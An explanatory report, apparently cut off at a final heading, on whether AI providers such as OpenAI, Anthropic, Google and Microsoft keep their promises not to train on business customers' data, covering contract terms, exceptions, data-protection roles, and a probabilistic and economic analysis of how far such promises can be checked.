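# AI companies' promises not to train on business customers' data, and how far they can be checked

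## What is promised, and how a conversation could become training data

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from text, including the conversations people have with them. How a developer may use a conversation depends largely on who the customer is. Under consumer terms, which cover free and paid individual accounts, several companies train on conversations unless the user opts out. Under commercial terms, which cover business plans and access through a programming interface (API), the same companies promise not to train on a customer's inputs and outputs unless the customer agrees (the "training exclusion"). A business has little direct way to check whether the provider keeps this promise, because the logs, datasets and training runs are all inside the provider's systems.

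King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, analysed 28 policy documents from six US developers, mostly as they stood in May 2025. They concluded that all six appear to train on consumer chats by default, and that developers typically exclude enterprise users' data from training. Amazon's written policies didn't address training on consumer chats, so the researchers inferred its practice from a notice in the chat window. The study establishes what the companies disclose, which may not match what they do.

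### One contract, two accounts

Suppose an employee of a manufacturer wants a summary of a draft supply contract that contains prices, a penalty clause and the names of the two people who will sign it. The employee pastes the draft into a personal chatbot account one day and into an account the employer pays for the next. Both accounts may use the same model and return nearly identical summaries, but the AI company's promise not to train on business customers' data covers only the copy in the employer's account.

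Commercial terms, however strict, do not protect text that employees enter outside them, which happens often. The National Cybersecurity Alliance, in *Oh Behave! The 2026 Cybersecurity Attitudes And Behaviors Report* (2026), surveyed 5,000 adults in five countries. Of those who use AI at work, 32% had shared sensitive company information with an AI tool without their employer knowing, and 43% said their employer had not clearly explained what they may share. Akamai, which sells security products and so has an interest in the figure, estimates that nearly half of enterprise AI interactions run through personal accounts. In a letter to the acting director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, Senator Charles Grassley (2026) asked about a Politico report that the director had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT.

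### From prompt to training run

When the employee submits the contract, the text goes to the provider's servers and the model produces a summary. This does not change the model. A model consists of a large set of numbers called weights, and OpenAI explains in *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* that training adjusts the weights, whereas answering a request only uses them. The contract can affect a later model only if the provider saves it, selects it and uses it in a training run. The training exclusion can fail at any of these stages. It also depends on the provider's systems marking the company copy as commercial data when it arrives, because every later step relies on that mark. If the employee has connected an outside company's tool to the chatbot, part of the text may also go to that company, under its own policy.

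At the next stage, the conversation is logged. In its guide to API data, OpenAI distinguishes abuse monitoring logs from application state. The logs can contain prompts and answers, and OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days by default. Application state is whatever a feature must save to work, and some of it, such as a stored conversation, remains until the customer deletes it. Consumer data can be stored much longer. In its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), Anthropic set a period of five years for users who allow training and kept 30 days for those who do not. So the company copy is ordinarily stored for some weeks. During those weeks, the exclusion holds only if every process that gathers training data either cannot draw on the store or skips what carries the commercial mark.

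The company then selects which conversations to use for training. The account type and the user's settings decide most cases, but there are exceptions. OpenAI tells individual users, in *How your data is used to improve model performance*, that opting out covers only new conversations, and that it may still train on an entire conversation if they give a thumbs up or thumbs down. Anthropic says of consumer accounts, in *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, that it may use conversations flagged for safety review to train the models that detect misuse. Its version of that page for commercial customers, *How do you use personal data in model training?*, lists exceptions for business data too, covering customers who join its Development Partner Program and material that someone reports through the feedback buttons. An employee who clicks thumbs down on a poor summary of a contract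 could therefore make that contract available for training without the provider breaking its promise to the employer.

The provider then filters whatever it has selected. Anthropic removes the link between a consumer chat and the user's ID, then filters or obscures sensitive data. OpenAI also separates conversations from accounts, according to the diagram in its *Privacy designed with intelligence* (2025), and uses a tool to mask names, phone numbers and email addresses in training data. These steps protect people better than they protect businesses. In the supply contract, they would probably mask the two signatories' names but leave the prices and the penalty clause, which are not personal information. Removing the account ID also makes checking harder. If the company copy were included by mistake, the filtered text would no longer show whose it was, and an auditor who looked at the dataset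 would have trouble tracing it back. People may also read the text at this stage. King and colleagues found that both Google and OpenAI describe human review of chats for training, and that Google asks users not to enter confidential information for that reason.

The provider now combines the surviving conversations with web pages, licensed material and text from paid trainers to form a dataset. Outsiders learn little about its contents. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, which state law requires, lists users as a source of data but does not specify which users or which products. On a page for business buyers, *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, OpenAI lists public data, partners' data and its own researchers' material, but not users. The manufacturer could not learn from either list whether the dataset included a particular contract.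 OpenAI also says that it increasingly trains on synthetic data, which its models generate, in some cases from existing information. A model could in principle rewrite a contract as a practice exercise, so that the dataset contained the contract's substance but not its original text. OpenAI does not say that it does this with business data, and a sensible reading of the exclusion would forbid it, but a search of the dataset for exact copies would not detect it.

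The training run is the last step. In OpenAI's diagram, feedback from users whose settings allow it enters during post-training, when developers refine a model that has already learned from a large body of text. Each example changes the model's weights slightly. OpenAI states that the resulting model keeps no copies of what it learned from. But the company also removes duplicates to lower the risk of repetition and trains its models to repeat training data less, and neither measure would be needed if repetition never occurred. Deleting the log after the run accomplishes little because, as King and colleagues point out, a developer may keep using a model that learned from data it has since erased. The last good opportunity to keep the company copy out is a check of the assembled dataset before training starts.

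### Four promises that are easy to confuse

An employer who asks whether a provider "uses" its data could be asking whether the provider trains on the data, stores it, lets staff read it, or learns from it in some other way. Providers make separate promises about these, with separate exceptions, and can keep one while breaking another.

AI companies ordinarily store business customers' data without training on it. For most API functions, OpenAI's guide lists "No" under training and "30 days" under abuse monitoring. Anthropic introduced 30-day storage with its Fable 5 model. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, it explained that it needs stored data to detect misuse spread over many sessions and accounts, and said that it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission. Individuals can also have their chats stored but not used for training. OpenAI's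 *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model training?* describes a setting that turns off training and keeps the chat history. A provider could keep its promise about storage while breaking its promise about training, by copying the contract into a training dataset on the third day and deleting the log on the thirtieth.

A company's staff may read data that it does not train on. Under an arrangement called Safety Retention, OpenAI may store content that its classifiers flag as a possible violation of its rules, and staff may review it. If a classifier wrongly flagged the supply contract, perhaps because it concerned industrial chemicals, a reviewer could read the prices. Under another arrangement, Private Retention, OpenAI stores the content in encrypted form and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. In consumer accounts, OpenAI staff may open a conversation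 for reasons that include support requests, legal matters and, if the user has not opted out, model improvement. The company says it logs each access.

Providers make the fourth promise least often. They keep usage metadata, which records volumes, features and timings rather than the content of prompts and answers. OpenAI's guide classes such records as "system data", a category that includes usage statistics, support requests and structured output schemas. A schema is a template in which a developer names the fields an answer should contain. A contract template with a field for the highest acceptable price would reveal something about the business using it. A provider might also notice from its statistics that many manufacturers upload supply contracts, and build a contract-review product with training data from elsewhere. A manufacturer's legal-software supplier might object, but the provider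 would not have broken its promise not to train on inputs and outputs.

### Controller and processor

European data protection law treats the two accounts differently. The European Data Protection Board's *Data controller or data processor* explains that a controller decides why and how an organisation processes personal data, while a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf and only on its instructions. A provider that trains on the personal copy of the contract does so for its own purpose, so it is the controller for that use and needs its own legal ground. OpenAI relies on its "legitimate interests" in improving its models. For the company copy, the employer is the controller. Anthropic describes itself as the processor for its business plans. A contract annex called a data processing addendum (DPA) sets limits on what a processor may do with the data. In its *Data Processing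 Addendum*, Anthropic promises to process customers' personal data only to provide or maintain the service and on the customer's documented instructions, unless the law requires otherwise.

Business plans usually use this arrangement because the employer is responsible to the two signatories for what happens to their details, and it could hardly meet that responsibility if its supplier were free to find new uses for them. The law also requires a processor to accept certain contract terms, including that it delete or return the data when the service ends, prove compliance on request, and allow audits by the customer or an auditor the customer appoints.

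A provider that trained a general model on such data without an instruction would be acting outside its role as a processor. Article 29 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), forbids a processor to process data except on the controller's instructions or when the law requires it. Article 28(10), in the UK text that the law firm Fieldfisher reproduces in *Article 28 GDPR*, treats a processor that sets its own purposes as a controller for that processing. The French regulator, CNIL, applies the same reasoning in *Determining the legal qualification of AI system providers*, where a streaming service that reuses customer data to train a recommendation system is the controller of the new use. A provider's legal role therefore depends on what it does with the data, and it cannot keep a processor's lighter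 duties just by calling itself a processor.

The roles apply to personal data, so they cover the signatories' names but do little to protect the prices. For the prices, the manufacturer depends on an ordinary contract clause, such as the one in Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* that bars the company from training models on customer content. The customer also couldn't tell from the addendum whether a provider had secretly trained on its data.

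### Five kinds of evidence

The same difficulty affects every kind of evidence for the training exclusion, to varying degrees. The kinds can be roughly ranked, from the provider's word alone to designs that prevent the provider from deciding whether to train on the data.

| Kind of evidence | What the customer has | How it could look the same after a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | The provider's own statement, with no outside check | The provider is lying, or has not noticed its own mistake |
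| Signed contract | A legal duty, and a remedy if the provider violates it | The wording does not change, and the remedy helps only a customer who finds out |
| Attestation report or certification | An outside professional's finding on the provider's controls or management system | The breach lay outside the systems, controls or period examined |
| Direct test | The result of probing a model for traces of particular text | The model learned from the text but shows no trace that the test can detect |
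| Technical guarantee | A design that prevents the provider from reading or keeping the text | The design has a flaw, or an exception applies |

Customers do not always distinguish between these. Sonoma State University, in *Will my information be used to train ChatGPT's models?*, tells its users that language in its agreement with OpenAI "ensures" that nobody trains on their data. Contract language creates a duty and a reason to respect it, but it cannot ensure compliance. Assertions also go out of date. In June 2024 the software developer Simon Willison (2024) quoted a statement by Anthropic that it had so far trained its generative models on no customer or user data. A little over a year later, the company changed its consumer terms to permit such training unless users decline.

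The value of each kind of evidence depends on how likely it would be to look the same if the provider had broken the promise. In probability theory, evidence multiplies the odds that the promise holds by the chance of seeing that evidence if the provider kept the promise, divided by the chance of seeing it if the provider broke it. For example, a test might detect a breach half the time and never give a false alarm. A clean result would then be certain if the provider kept the promise and have a 50% chance if it didn't, so it would double the odds that the promise holds. A denial that every honest provider would issue, and that 19 out of 20 promise-breakers would issue too, would raise the odds by about 5%. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show why a confident statement may count for less than a mediocre test.

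Strong evidence that a company keeps one promise may not show that it keeps another. OpenAI's page for business buyers mentions encryption close to its promise not to train on customers' data. Encrypting data in transit and in storage makes it harder for outsiders to steal. But the provider must hold the keys in some form for the model to read the text, so encryption has almost no bearing on whether the provider trains on it.

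## What the consumer and business terms say

The terms of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all let the company train on a consumer's data unless the consumer opts out, and on a business customer's data only if the customer opts in. The companies differ in the exceptions they make and in how long they store text.

OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, updated in August 2026, permits training on what individual users type or upload unless they opt out. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* ties training to a setting called Keep Activity, which also determines whether Google saves a person's chats with its Gemini assistant. Microsoft lets users of its consumer assistant, Copilot, opt out of training. GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site for storing and sharing code, sells a separate coding assistant, also called Copilot. The rules for that assistant are in GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement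 and Terms of Service*.

Business customers rely on contracts. The main ones are Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, OpenAI's May 2025 *Services Agreement* and Google Cloud's *Service terms*. Google also has a privacy page for Workspace, its office software for organisations, and Microsoft's product documentation covers Copilot in Microsoft 365, its office software.

| Terms | Trains by default | How to change it | Storage | Human or safety review | Main exceptions |
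|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumer | Yes | Opt out in settings | Until the user deletes a chat, then up to 30 days; longer for safety or legal reasons | Staff may open chats for support, legal matters and, without an opt-out, model improvement | A thumbs up or down can release a whole conversation for training |
| OpenAI, business | No | Customer opts in, through a dashboard for the API | API logs: 30 days by default. Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare customers set their own period | Staff may review content that classifiers flag | Feedback; abuse prevention; weaker protection for beta services |
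| Anthropic, consumer | Yes | Choose at signup or in settings | Five years with training allowed, 30 days without | Safety review of flagged chats | Feedback and flagged chats, even after an opt-out |
| Anthropic, business | No | Customer turns on Development Partner Mode | 30 days with Fable 5; deletion on request, with exceptions | Safety review on models that Anthropic designates | Feedback; weaker protection for beta services |
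| Google, consumer (Gemini) | Yes, while Keep Activity is on | Turn Keep Activity off or use temporary chats | 18 months by default; 72 hours with the setting off; up to three years for reviewed chats | People review a subset of chats | Feedback can include the last 24 hours of chats |
| Google, business (Workspace) | No | Customer gives permission or an instruction | Gemini app: 18 months by default, 36 at most. Side panel in office apps: 90 days to indefinite | None for training outside the customer's domain without permission | Feedback improves products but does not train the models behind Workspace's AI |
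| Microsoft and GitHub, consumer | Yes | Opt out in each product's settings | Microsoft Copilot: 18 months by default | GitHub's terms limit staff access to private code stores | GitHub can train on private code that a user enters into Copilot |
| Microsoft and GitHub, business | No | GitHub: not offered in the April 2026 change | GitHub: under the customer's Data Protection Agreement | GitHub: under the same agreement | Microsoft's statement covers foundation models |

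The effect of opting out varies by company. When a Gemini user turns Keep Activity off, Google still stores new chats for 72 hours, and human reviewers may still read them for safety. Google can also still turn chats into anonymised data to improve its services. At GitHub, an opt-out stops collection from that point on. Microsoft said in 2024 that an opt-out would exclude past as well as future data, according to Axios' *What Microsoft's AI knows about you* (2024). Presumably this means that Microsoft leaves old conversations out of later training runs.

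A business account does not guarantee shorter storage either. Workspace administrators can set the Gemini app to delete conversations after 3, 18 or 36 months, and the default is 18, the same as for consumers. Anthropic stores an individual's chats for 30 days if they decline training. The manufacturer's draft supply contract could therefore stay on Google's servers for 18 months under a business plan without Google breaching the training exclusion.

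### How the consumer defaults changed

Since 2024, AI companies have changed their consumer terms to permit more training on users' data, and each time they have exempted their business plans. Axios reported in November 2024 that Microsoft was training on consumer data from Bing, MSN, the consumer Copilot and interactions with ads, in certain countries including the US. Microsoft said it did not train its foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind its products, on content from Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook or Teams. Microsoft explained in *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* that real consumer interactions provide broader and more varied training data that could help its models learn colloquial phrases and local references.

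Anthropic followed in August 2025. Until then it had trained on individuals' chats only if they opted in. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, documented the reversal for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to online terms. Anthropic described the change as giving users a choice. New users choose when they sign up. Existing users saw a pop-up and had until October 8, 2025 to accept the new terms, after which they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. The two descriptions are compatible because Anthropic asked everyone, but its terms now allow training on the chats of anyone who does not decline.

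The change applied to the Free, Pro and Max plans, including use of the coding tool Claude Code from those accounts. Anthropic exempted Claude for Work, its government and education products, and the API, including access through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms. The new rules covered only new or resumed conversations, so an old chat became eligible for training once the user returned to it. Anthropic promised not to use deleted conversations in future training. The five-year storage period that the change introduced for people who allow training also applies to feedback.

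ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms, reproduces a clause under which Anthropic will still train on an opted-out user's material if the user submits it as feedback or Anthropic flags it for safety review. Anthropic may use flagged material for purposes that include detecting harmful content, enforcing its policies and advancing its safety research. Safety research is a broad purpose, particularly for a company that calls itself an AI safety and research company.

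On April 24, 2026, GitHub changed its terms and began training on data from Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ users unless they opted out. It left the terms for Copilot Business and Copilot Enterprise unchanged. According to The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models*, the data include prompts, outputs, code snippets, filenames, repository structure and feedback. GitHub's chief product officer, Mario Rodriguez, said that real-world usage data improves the models, and that programmers accepted more of Copilot's suggestions after internal tests with data from Microsoft employees. Users who had already opted out of letting GitHub collect such data for product improvement kept that setting.

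GitHub does not train on code stored in a private repository, but when a programmer works on that code with Copilot, the prompts include fragments of it, and GitHub may train on those prompts. A self-employed developer on the Pro plan could reasonably read "we don't train on private repositories" as covering all the code in them, even though some of it may end up in a training dataset. GitHub may also share the data with Microsoft for AI development, and says that a user's opt-out applies there too.

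Anthropic and GitHub both apply business terms to organisational accounts and consumer terms to individual ones. This includes paid individual plans such as Claude Max and Copilot Pro+, which remain on consumer terms. Small firms are the most exposed, because their staff may well assume that a paid professional subscription comes with business protection.

### The Stanford study and what has changed since

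The 2025 study by King, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford gives a baseline for these changes. The researchers examined documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, using a coding scheme drawn mainly from California's consumer privacy law. They compared what each company collects, whether it trains on chats, and how long it keeps them. They found that training on consumer chats was a common default, that some companies kept chats indefinitely, and that four of the six appeared to train on children's chats. They also concluded that the policies often left out essential information.

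Their main finding still holds. Under the terms in force in late 2026, the four companies compared here train on consumer chats unless the user opts out. Anthropic would have been the exception under its terms before the August 2025 change. GitHub has since added a large group of programmers to the users whose data may be used for training. Storage periods also remain long. OpenAI keeps an individual's saved chats until the user deletes them, and deleting them does not remove text that OpenAI has already separated from the account for model improvement. Google lets consumers choose indefinite storage.

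The study's other finding, that developers typically exclude enterprise data from training, is also still true of the headline terms. But the exclusion has qualifications, which a business customer has to look for in several documents.

### The business promise, clause by clause

OpenAI tells business customers that it does not train on their data "by default", which means that a customer can allow it. Under the Services Agreement, OpenAI "will not use Customer Content to develop or improve the Services" unless the customer explicitly agrees. The corresponding clause in OpenAI's *Business terms*, apparently an older document, did not include this exception. Anthropic's main contract still has no exception to its rule that Anthropic "may not train models on Customer Content from Services". However, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* let it train on what a customer submits if the customer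 turns on Development Partner Mode. If the main contract and the *Service Specific Terms* conflict, the latter prevail.

An opt-in protects a business only if the right person controls it. Anthropic's customers permit training by enabling a setting, and OpenAI's API customers opt in through a dashboard. An administrator could in principle agree for the whole organisation without consulting its lawyers. Msamo, a Google Cloud customer, asked on Google's forum in *Clarification on Training Restriction Clause in GCP Terms* how to verify whether permission had been given, and whether any setting in the console would show it. These are sensible questions for any buyer, since an apparent breach could be a use that the business had authorised and forgotten.

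Google's clause also has an exception for the customer's "instruction", and customers can give instructions without noticing. For example, Google Cloud offers a feature that bases answers on Google Maps. Its terms say that Google stores prompts and outputs for 30 days and that the customer "instructs" Google to allow their use for debugging and testing. Customers give this instruction by using the feature. It does not cover training a model, but it shows how a standard term can supply the customer's consent.

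The promises also differ in which uses and models they cover. OpenAI's promise not to "develop or improve" its services covers more than training. It would also stop engineers from studying customers' supply contracts to design a contract-review feature. Anthropic's ban is on training, but a separate clause makes customer content confidential and lets Anthropic use it only to exercise its rights and meet its duties under the contract. Google Cloud's restriction covers "any AI/ML models", which would include the small classifiers that detect misuse. Google's summary for Workspace is narrower and refers to the generative models that support Workspace's own AI services. Microsoft's statement concerns foundation models, so on its own it leaves open whether Microsoft could train a smaller, specialised model on customers' prompts. Customers would have to look in their contracts for a wider promise.

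Feedback is the exception that ordinary employees are most likely to trigger. OpenAI takes the right to "use and exploit" feedback without restriction, and Anthropic may use it without obligation to the customer. Anthropic's clause does not specify whether feedback includes the conversation it refers to, but according to its help page, the company treats material reported through the feedback buttons as available for training. Google is more protective. In Workspace's office apps, it receives the prompt, the output and any source documents only if the employee leaves the relevant boxes ticked. It may keep feedback for up to 18 months and use it to fix bugs and improve safety features, but it promises not to use it to train the models behind Workspace's AI.

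The terms are less clear about training for safety purposes. OpenAI may use customer content to enforce its policies and prevent abuse, but this permission probably does not let it train a misuse classifier on a customer's prompts. The next sentence of the agreement forbids using the content to develop or improve the services, and a classifier that screens requests is arguably part of them. However, the agreement does not address the point directly, and OpenAI could argue that the classifier is necessary to prevent abuse. Anthropic may store inputs and outputs and carry out safety reviews for models it designates as "Covered Models", even for customers with a zero data retention arrangement. That clause does not mention training, so the ban in the main contract should still apply. Storage of this kind became a matter of dispute in 2026.

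Most of these protections do not cover usage metadata because the contracts define customer content as inputs and outputs. In terms for customers who reached its models through Google's cloud, Anthropic (2024) defined "Usage Data", such as the volume of a customer's use, as a separate category. Anthropic used this data to monitor compliance and understand how the service performed. Google Cloud also excludes the names customers give their projects from customer data, and warns customers not to put confidential information in them. A project named after a company the customer secretly plans to buy would reveal the plan, and the training restriction would not cover the name.

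The training exclusion still formally covers preview features, but the other contractual protections are weaker. Google Cloud's data processing terms do not apply to previews unless Google says otherwise, and Google advises against using previews for personal data. OpenAI does not apply the same security measures and auditing to beta services as to its other services, and accepts no liability for them. Anthropic limits its liability for beta services to $1,000 or the customer's fees for the past year, whichever is less. A business that wants to rely on the exclusion would do best to keep sensitive documents out of anything marked "beta", "preview" or "experimental".

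### What is in the contract and what is on a web page

At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the training exclusion, the customer's opt-in and the special rules for previews are contract terms. OpenAI and Anthropic also cover feedback in their contracts, whereas Google uses a web page to explain how it handles Workspace feedback and to give its assurance about human review. OpenAI also uses a web page to tell customers of ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare that they control how long it stores their data. The deletion clause in its Services Agreement instead covers the end of the contract, when OpenAI has 30 days to delete customer content unless an exception applies.

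A company that breaks a contract term owes its customer a remedy. Laws against deceptive business practices can also apply to a statement on a help page, but the company can rewrite the page whenever it likes. OpenAI partly closed this gap in its older business terms by promising to process and store content in accordance with its "Enterprise privacy commitments", which made the web page part of the contract. The equivalent clause in the May 2025 agreement does not refer to those commitments.

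Many contract terms are on editable web pages too. Anthropic can change its commercial terms by posting a new version, which takes effect after 30 days, or immediately if it responds to a change in law. A customer that never checks the page could miss the new version. Changes are not retroactive, so if Anthropic dropped its training ban, content already submitted should stay protected. A large customer can negotiate a signed agreement with its own rules for amendments, but a small firm that clicks "accept" usually gets the standard terms, including anything the provider later adds.

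Documents that the contract incorporates can change it in the same way. An apparently earlier version of Anthropic's service-specific terms ended with the Development Partner Program and had no clause on Covered Models. The current version has such a clause, which overrides promises of zero data retention. Similarly, OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on November 13, 2026, prevail over the customer's agreement where the two conflict.

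Under those service terms, OpenAI's business terms do not apply to OpenAI Academy, its free learning site, even when an employee signs in with a work account. The service terms also give OpenAI an irrevocable licence to use, test, copy and modify any custom version of ChatGPT that an employee builds and shares, along with the material inside it. The licence does not mention training, so the promise not to train on business data probably still applies, but a manufacturer might hesitate to upload its price list to such a tool.

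### Software vendors in between

Many businesses never sign a contract with an AI lab. They buy software for managing contracts, sales or customer support, and the software vendor sends their text to a lab's API. If the manufacturer manages its supply contracts with a program built on Claude, the "customer" in Anthropic's terms is the vendor. Anthropic's ban on training still covers the manufacturer's text, because it extends to what the vendor's users submit. But the ban binds only Anthropic. The vendor has its own copy of the supply contract, and its agreement with the manufacturer determines what it may do with that copy.

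The vendor also controls the opt-in. If it turned on Development Partner Mode, Anthropic could train on whatever the vendor submitted, including the manufacturer's prices, without breaking its promise, because its own customer had agreed. The vendor would have promised Anthropic that it had the rights to submit the text, and if that was untrue, the manufacturer might have a claim against the vendor.

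Anthropic prohibits customers from using its services to train competing models, and OpenAI has a comparable rule for outputs. These clauses protect the labs from competition, but they would not prevent a vendor from training its own contract-review model on documents its clients had uploaded, as long as it did not use the lab's service to do it.

Vendors often reserve broad rights over client data. PYMNTS's *Enterprise SaaS Contracts Are Secret AI Training Licenses* (2026), a business news article on contracts for software as a service (online subscription software), reports that the risk of AI training on this data lies in provisions written before generative AI existed. A clause that allows a vendor to "improve", "build" or "enhance" its products can extend to training AI models, unless the customer negotiates a limit. The article cites data from TermScout, which rates and certifies contracts,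 showing that in 92% of AI contracts vendors claimed rights to use data beyond what they needed to deliver the service, compared with a market average of 63%.

Those numbers support a weaker claim than the article's headline. The 92% figure is not the share of contracts that permit training, because a right to use data beyond delivering the service could cover compiling industry statistics or improving a search function. The analysis also dates from March 2025, and vendors may have rewritten their terms since. TermScout's business depends on customers wanting help with contracts. Whatever the percentage, a general right to "improve our products" gives a vendor a plausible basis for training, and a client that relies on the lab's promise may never have read the vendor's clause.

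GitHub's consumer terms have the same split. GitHub promises not to share inputs or outputs with outside AI model providers for their own independent training, but GitHub and Microsoft may train on the same material unless the user opts out.

A business can use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, where the platform hosts the model. According to Anthropic, it ordinarily has no access to the customer's inputs or outputs in this setup, except with Covered Models. The customer therefore has fewer companies to trust with its text, but the platform's terms matter more. Customers who buy Google Cloud through a reseller need to check whose organisational account holds their data. If it is the reseller's, Google's data processing addendum with the customer does not apply to that data, and Google handles it under its agreement with the reseller instead.

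The manufacturer would therefore need a promise from every company that receives its text. A useful clause in its contract with the software vendor would explicitly mention training and fine-tuning, cover the vendor's own models as well as the lab's, and forbid the vendor to opt in on the manufacturer's behalf. A vendor's assurance that "our AI provider does not train on your data" does not cover training by the vendor itself.

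### What a customer could do about a breach

If a provider trained on the manufacturer's supply contract without permission, the manufacturer would have grounds for a claim under the written terms, but the compensation could be small. Anthropic limits its liability for breaking the training ban to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and excludes lost profits and lost business. Unless the law overrode that limit, a manufacturer that had paid $20,000 could recover at most that amount, even if it lost a major client because its pricing secrets were exposed. OpenAI has the same 12-month cap but lifts it for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, so secret, deliberate training would expose it to a larger claim than an accidental mix-up in its data systems.

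Both companies send disputes to arbitration, a private alternative to court. Anthropic's customers also give up the right to join a class action, which matters because a training breach would probably affect many customers at once, each with a modest claim. They can still ask for an order to stop the conduct, but such an order might not undo the training, since it is difficult to remove one contract's influence from a finished model.

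The manufacturer would first have to discover a breach, which it could not do from the agreement alone. Some customers have a contractual right to audit, which might help. Without that right or some other lead, a customer would have little more than a suspicion to support a claim.

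## Incentives, and what an unverified denial is worth

A customer who cannot detect a breach must rely on the provider's word and a guess about its motives. While explaining in September 2026 why it had begun storing business customers' prompts for 30 days, Anthropic stated that it "has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission, and never will."

The statement combines a claim about the past with a promise about the future. The promise depends on decisions Anthropic has yet to make, and its commercial terms let it change the rules with 30 days' notice. The statement is very weak evidence that no breach has happened, but it does add something to the contract. The contract forbids training on inputs and outputs, whereas "enterprise data" would ordinarily mean anything a business customer sends or generates, and "never" covers years when Anthropic had other terms. If someone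 later exposed a breach, the company would struggle to argue that the fine print had allowed it.

### How far a denial moves the estimate

Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing manager thinks there is a 5% chance that a provider breaks its promise, and that every honest provider would deny training on business data, as would 98% of promise-breakers. Out of 1,000 such providers, 950 keep the promise and 50 break it. All 950 honest providers issue a denial, and so do 49 of the others. Since 49 of the 999 providers that issue a denial broke the promise, hearing a denial lowers the manager's estimate from 5% to 4.9%.

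A clean audit is much stronger evidence if the audit would have caught 60% of breaches, ignoring the incentives of an auditor paid by the provider. The audit would expose 30 of the 50 promise-breakers and pass the other 20 along with the 950 honest providers, so the manager's estimate for a provider that passes falls to about 2.1%. If the auditor never looked at training, all 1,000 providers pass and the manager learns nothing about the promise. These inputs are illustrative. The table also covers a more suspicious manager, who starts from an estimate of 30%.

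| What the manager learns | Chance of this if the provider broke the promise | Chance of this if the provider kept it | Estimate of a breach, starting from 5% | Estimate of a breach, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider denies it | 98% | 100% | 4.9% | 29.6% |
| A clean audit that catches 60% of breaches | 40% | 100% | 2.1% | 14.6% |
| A clean audit that did not examine training | 100% | 100% | 5% | 30% |

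The denial hardly changes either manager's opinion, so they disagree roughly as much as they did before. Their opinions depend far more on how they see the provider's incentives.

For accidental breaches, 98% is probably too low. If a wrongly labelled batch of company conversations slipped into a training dataset, the executives who approve public statements might never hear of it and would then deny it in good faith. Repeating a denial adds little evidence, because a company that would deny a breach on its blog would also deny it on a help page and in a sales meeting.

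A customer would learn more from a refusal to answer than from a denial. If 50 of 1,000 providers were breaking their promise, and about one of those 50 and one of the 950 honest providers declined to answer, a refusal would raise the customer's estimate that a provider is breaking its promise from 5% to about 50%. Providers presumably know how a refusal would look, which is one reason to expect a denial from all of them.

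### Cheap talk and credence goods

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and the listener cannot verify it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled such statements in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). A sender knows a fact, represented by a number between 0 and 1, and sends a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision, also a number, that affects them both. The sender wants a somewhat higher decision than the receiver would make with full information. Crawford and Sobel proved that the sender will then reveal at most a range containing the number, and that the ranges become coarser as the two parties' interests diverge. In their worked example, if the sender wants a decision 0.1 higher than the receiver does, the receiver can learn at most whether the number is above or below 0.3. The receiver learns nothing from the message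 if the gap is 0.25 or more.

The training exclusion is a harder case than the one Crawford and Sobel modelled. Their sender wants different decisions depending on the facts, so some information gets through. An AI provider wants customers to believe in the exclusion whether or not it honours it. If nothing deterred lying, every provider would make the same statement and customers should ignore it. In the invented example, the 2% of promise-breakers who decline to deny represent the effect of whatever deters lying, such as legal risk or the conscience of the person who has to sign the statement. A denial is evidence only to the extent that such deterrents work.

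Customers learn about most products by using them, but using an AI service doesn't show them whether the provider trains on their data. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) described qualities that buyers cannot judge even after use, unless they pay for more information. Economists now call products with such qualities credence goods. After a car repair, for example, the owner can tell that the car runs, but not whether the old part needed replacing. An AI service is partly a credence good. The manufacturer's staff can compare two providers' summaries of the supply contract and pick the better one, but they could use both services for ten years without learning which provider had trained on the contract.

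Competition therefore constrains the conduct that customers can see. The trade publication PPC Land reports that HubSpot, which makes marketing software, published new terms on July 1, 2026 and withdrew them within four days. Customers had asked how a setting for AI training interacted with a separate feature that pooled their data. They could react that quickly because the change was on a public page. If a provider left its terms unchanged but secretly broke them, its customers would see nothing to object to.

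### When a breach would not pay

Suppose a company treated a breach purely as a business decision. It would compare the gain from training on the data (G) with the loss it would suffer if caught (L), multiplied by the probability of being caught (p). The breach would lose money on average when p × L > G, or when p > G/L. With a gain of $50 million and a loss of $5 billion, p has to exceed only 1%. These figures are also illustrative, but they show how a reasonable person could trust the promise without an audit, since even a small chance of exposure should be enough to deter the company.

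If the data gave a lab a lead over its rivals worth $1 billion, the chance of exposure would have to exceed 20% for the expected loss to outweigh the gain. The formula treats the company as a single decision-maker, but a research manager under pressure to improve the next model might get most of the credit for better data, while shareholders would bear most of the $5 billion loss.

Accidental training on customers' data is harder to deter than deliberate training. Suppose a better system for labelling commercial data would cost $10 million and cut the chance of a serious mix-up from 3% to 1%. If a mix-up has a probability p of being exposed, and exposure would cost the company $5 billion, that reduction is worth 2% × p × $5 billion, or p × $100 million. A purely self-interested company would therefore buy the system only if the chance of exposure exceeded 10%. In this example, a 2% chance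 of exposure would stop the company from deliberately training on customers' data, but would give it too little reason to pay for preventing an accident.

### What business data is worth

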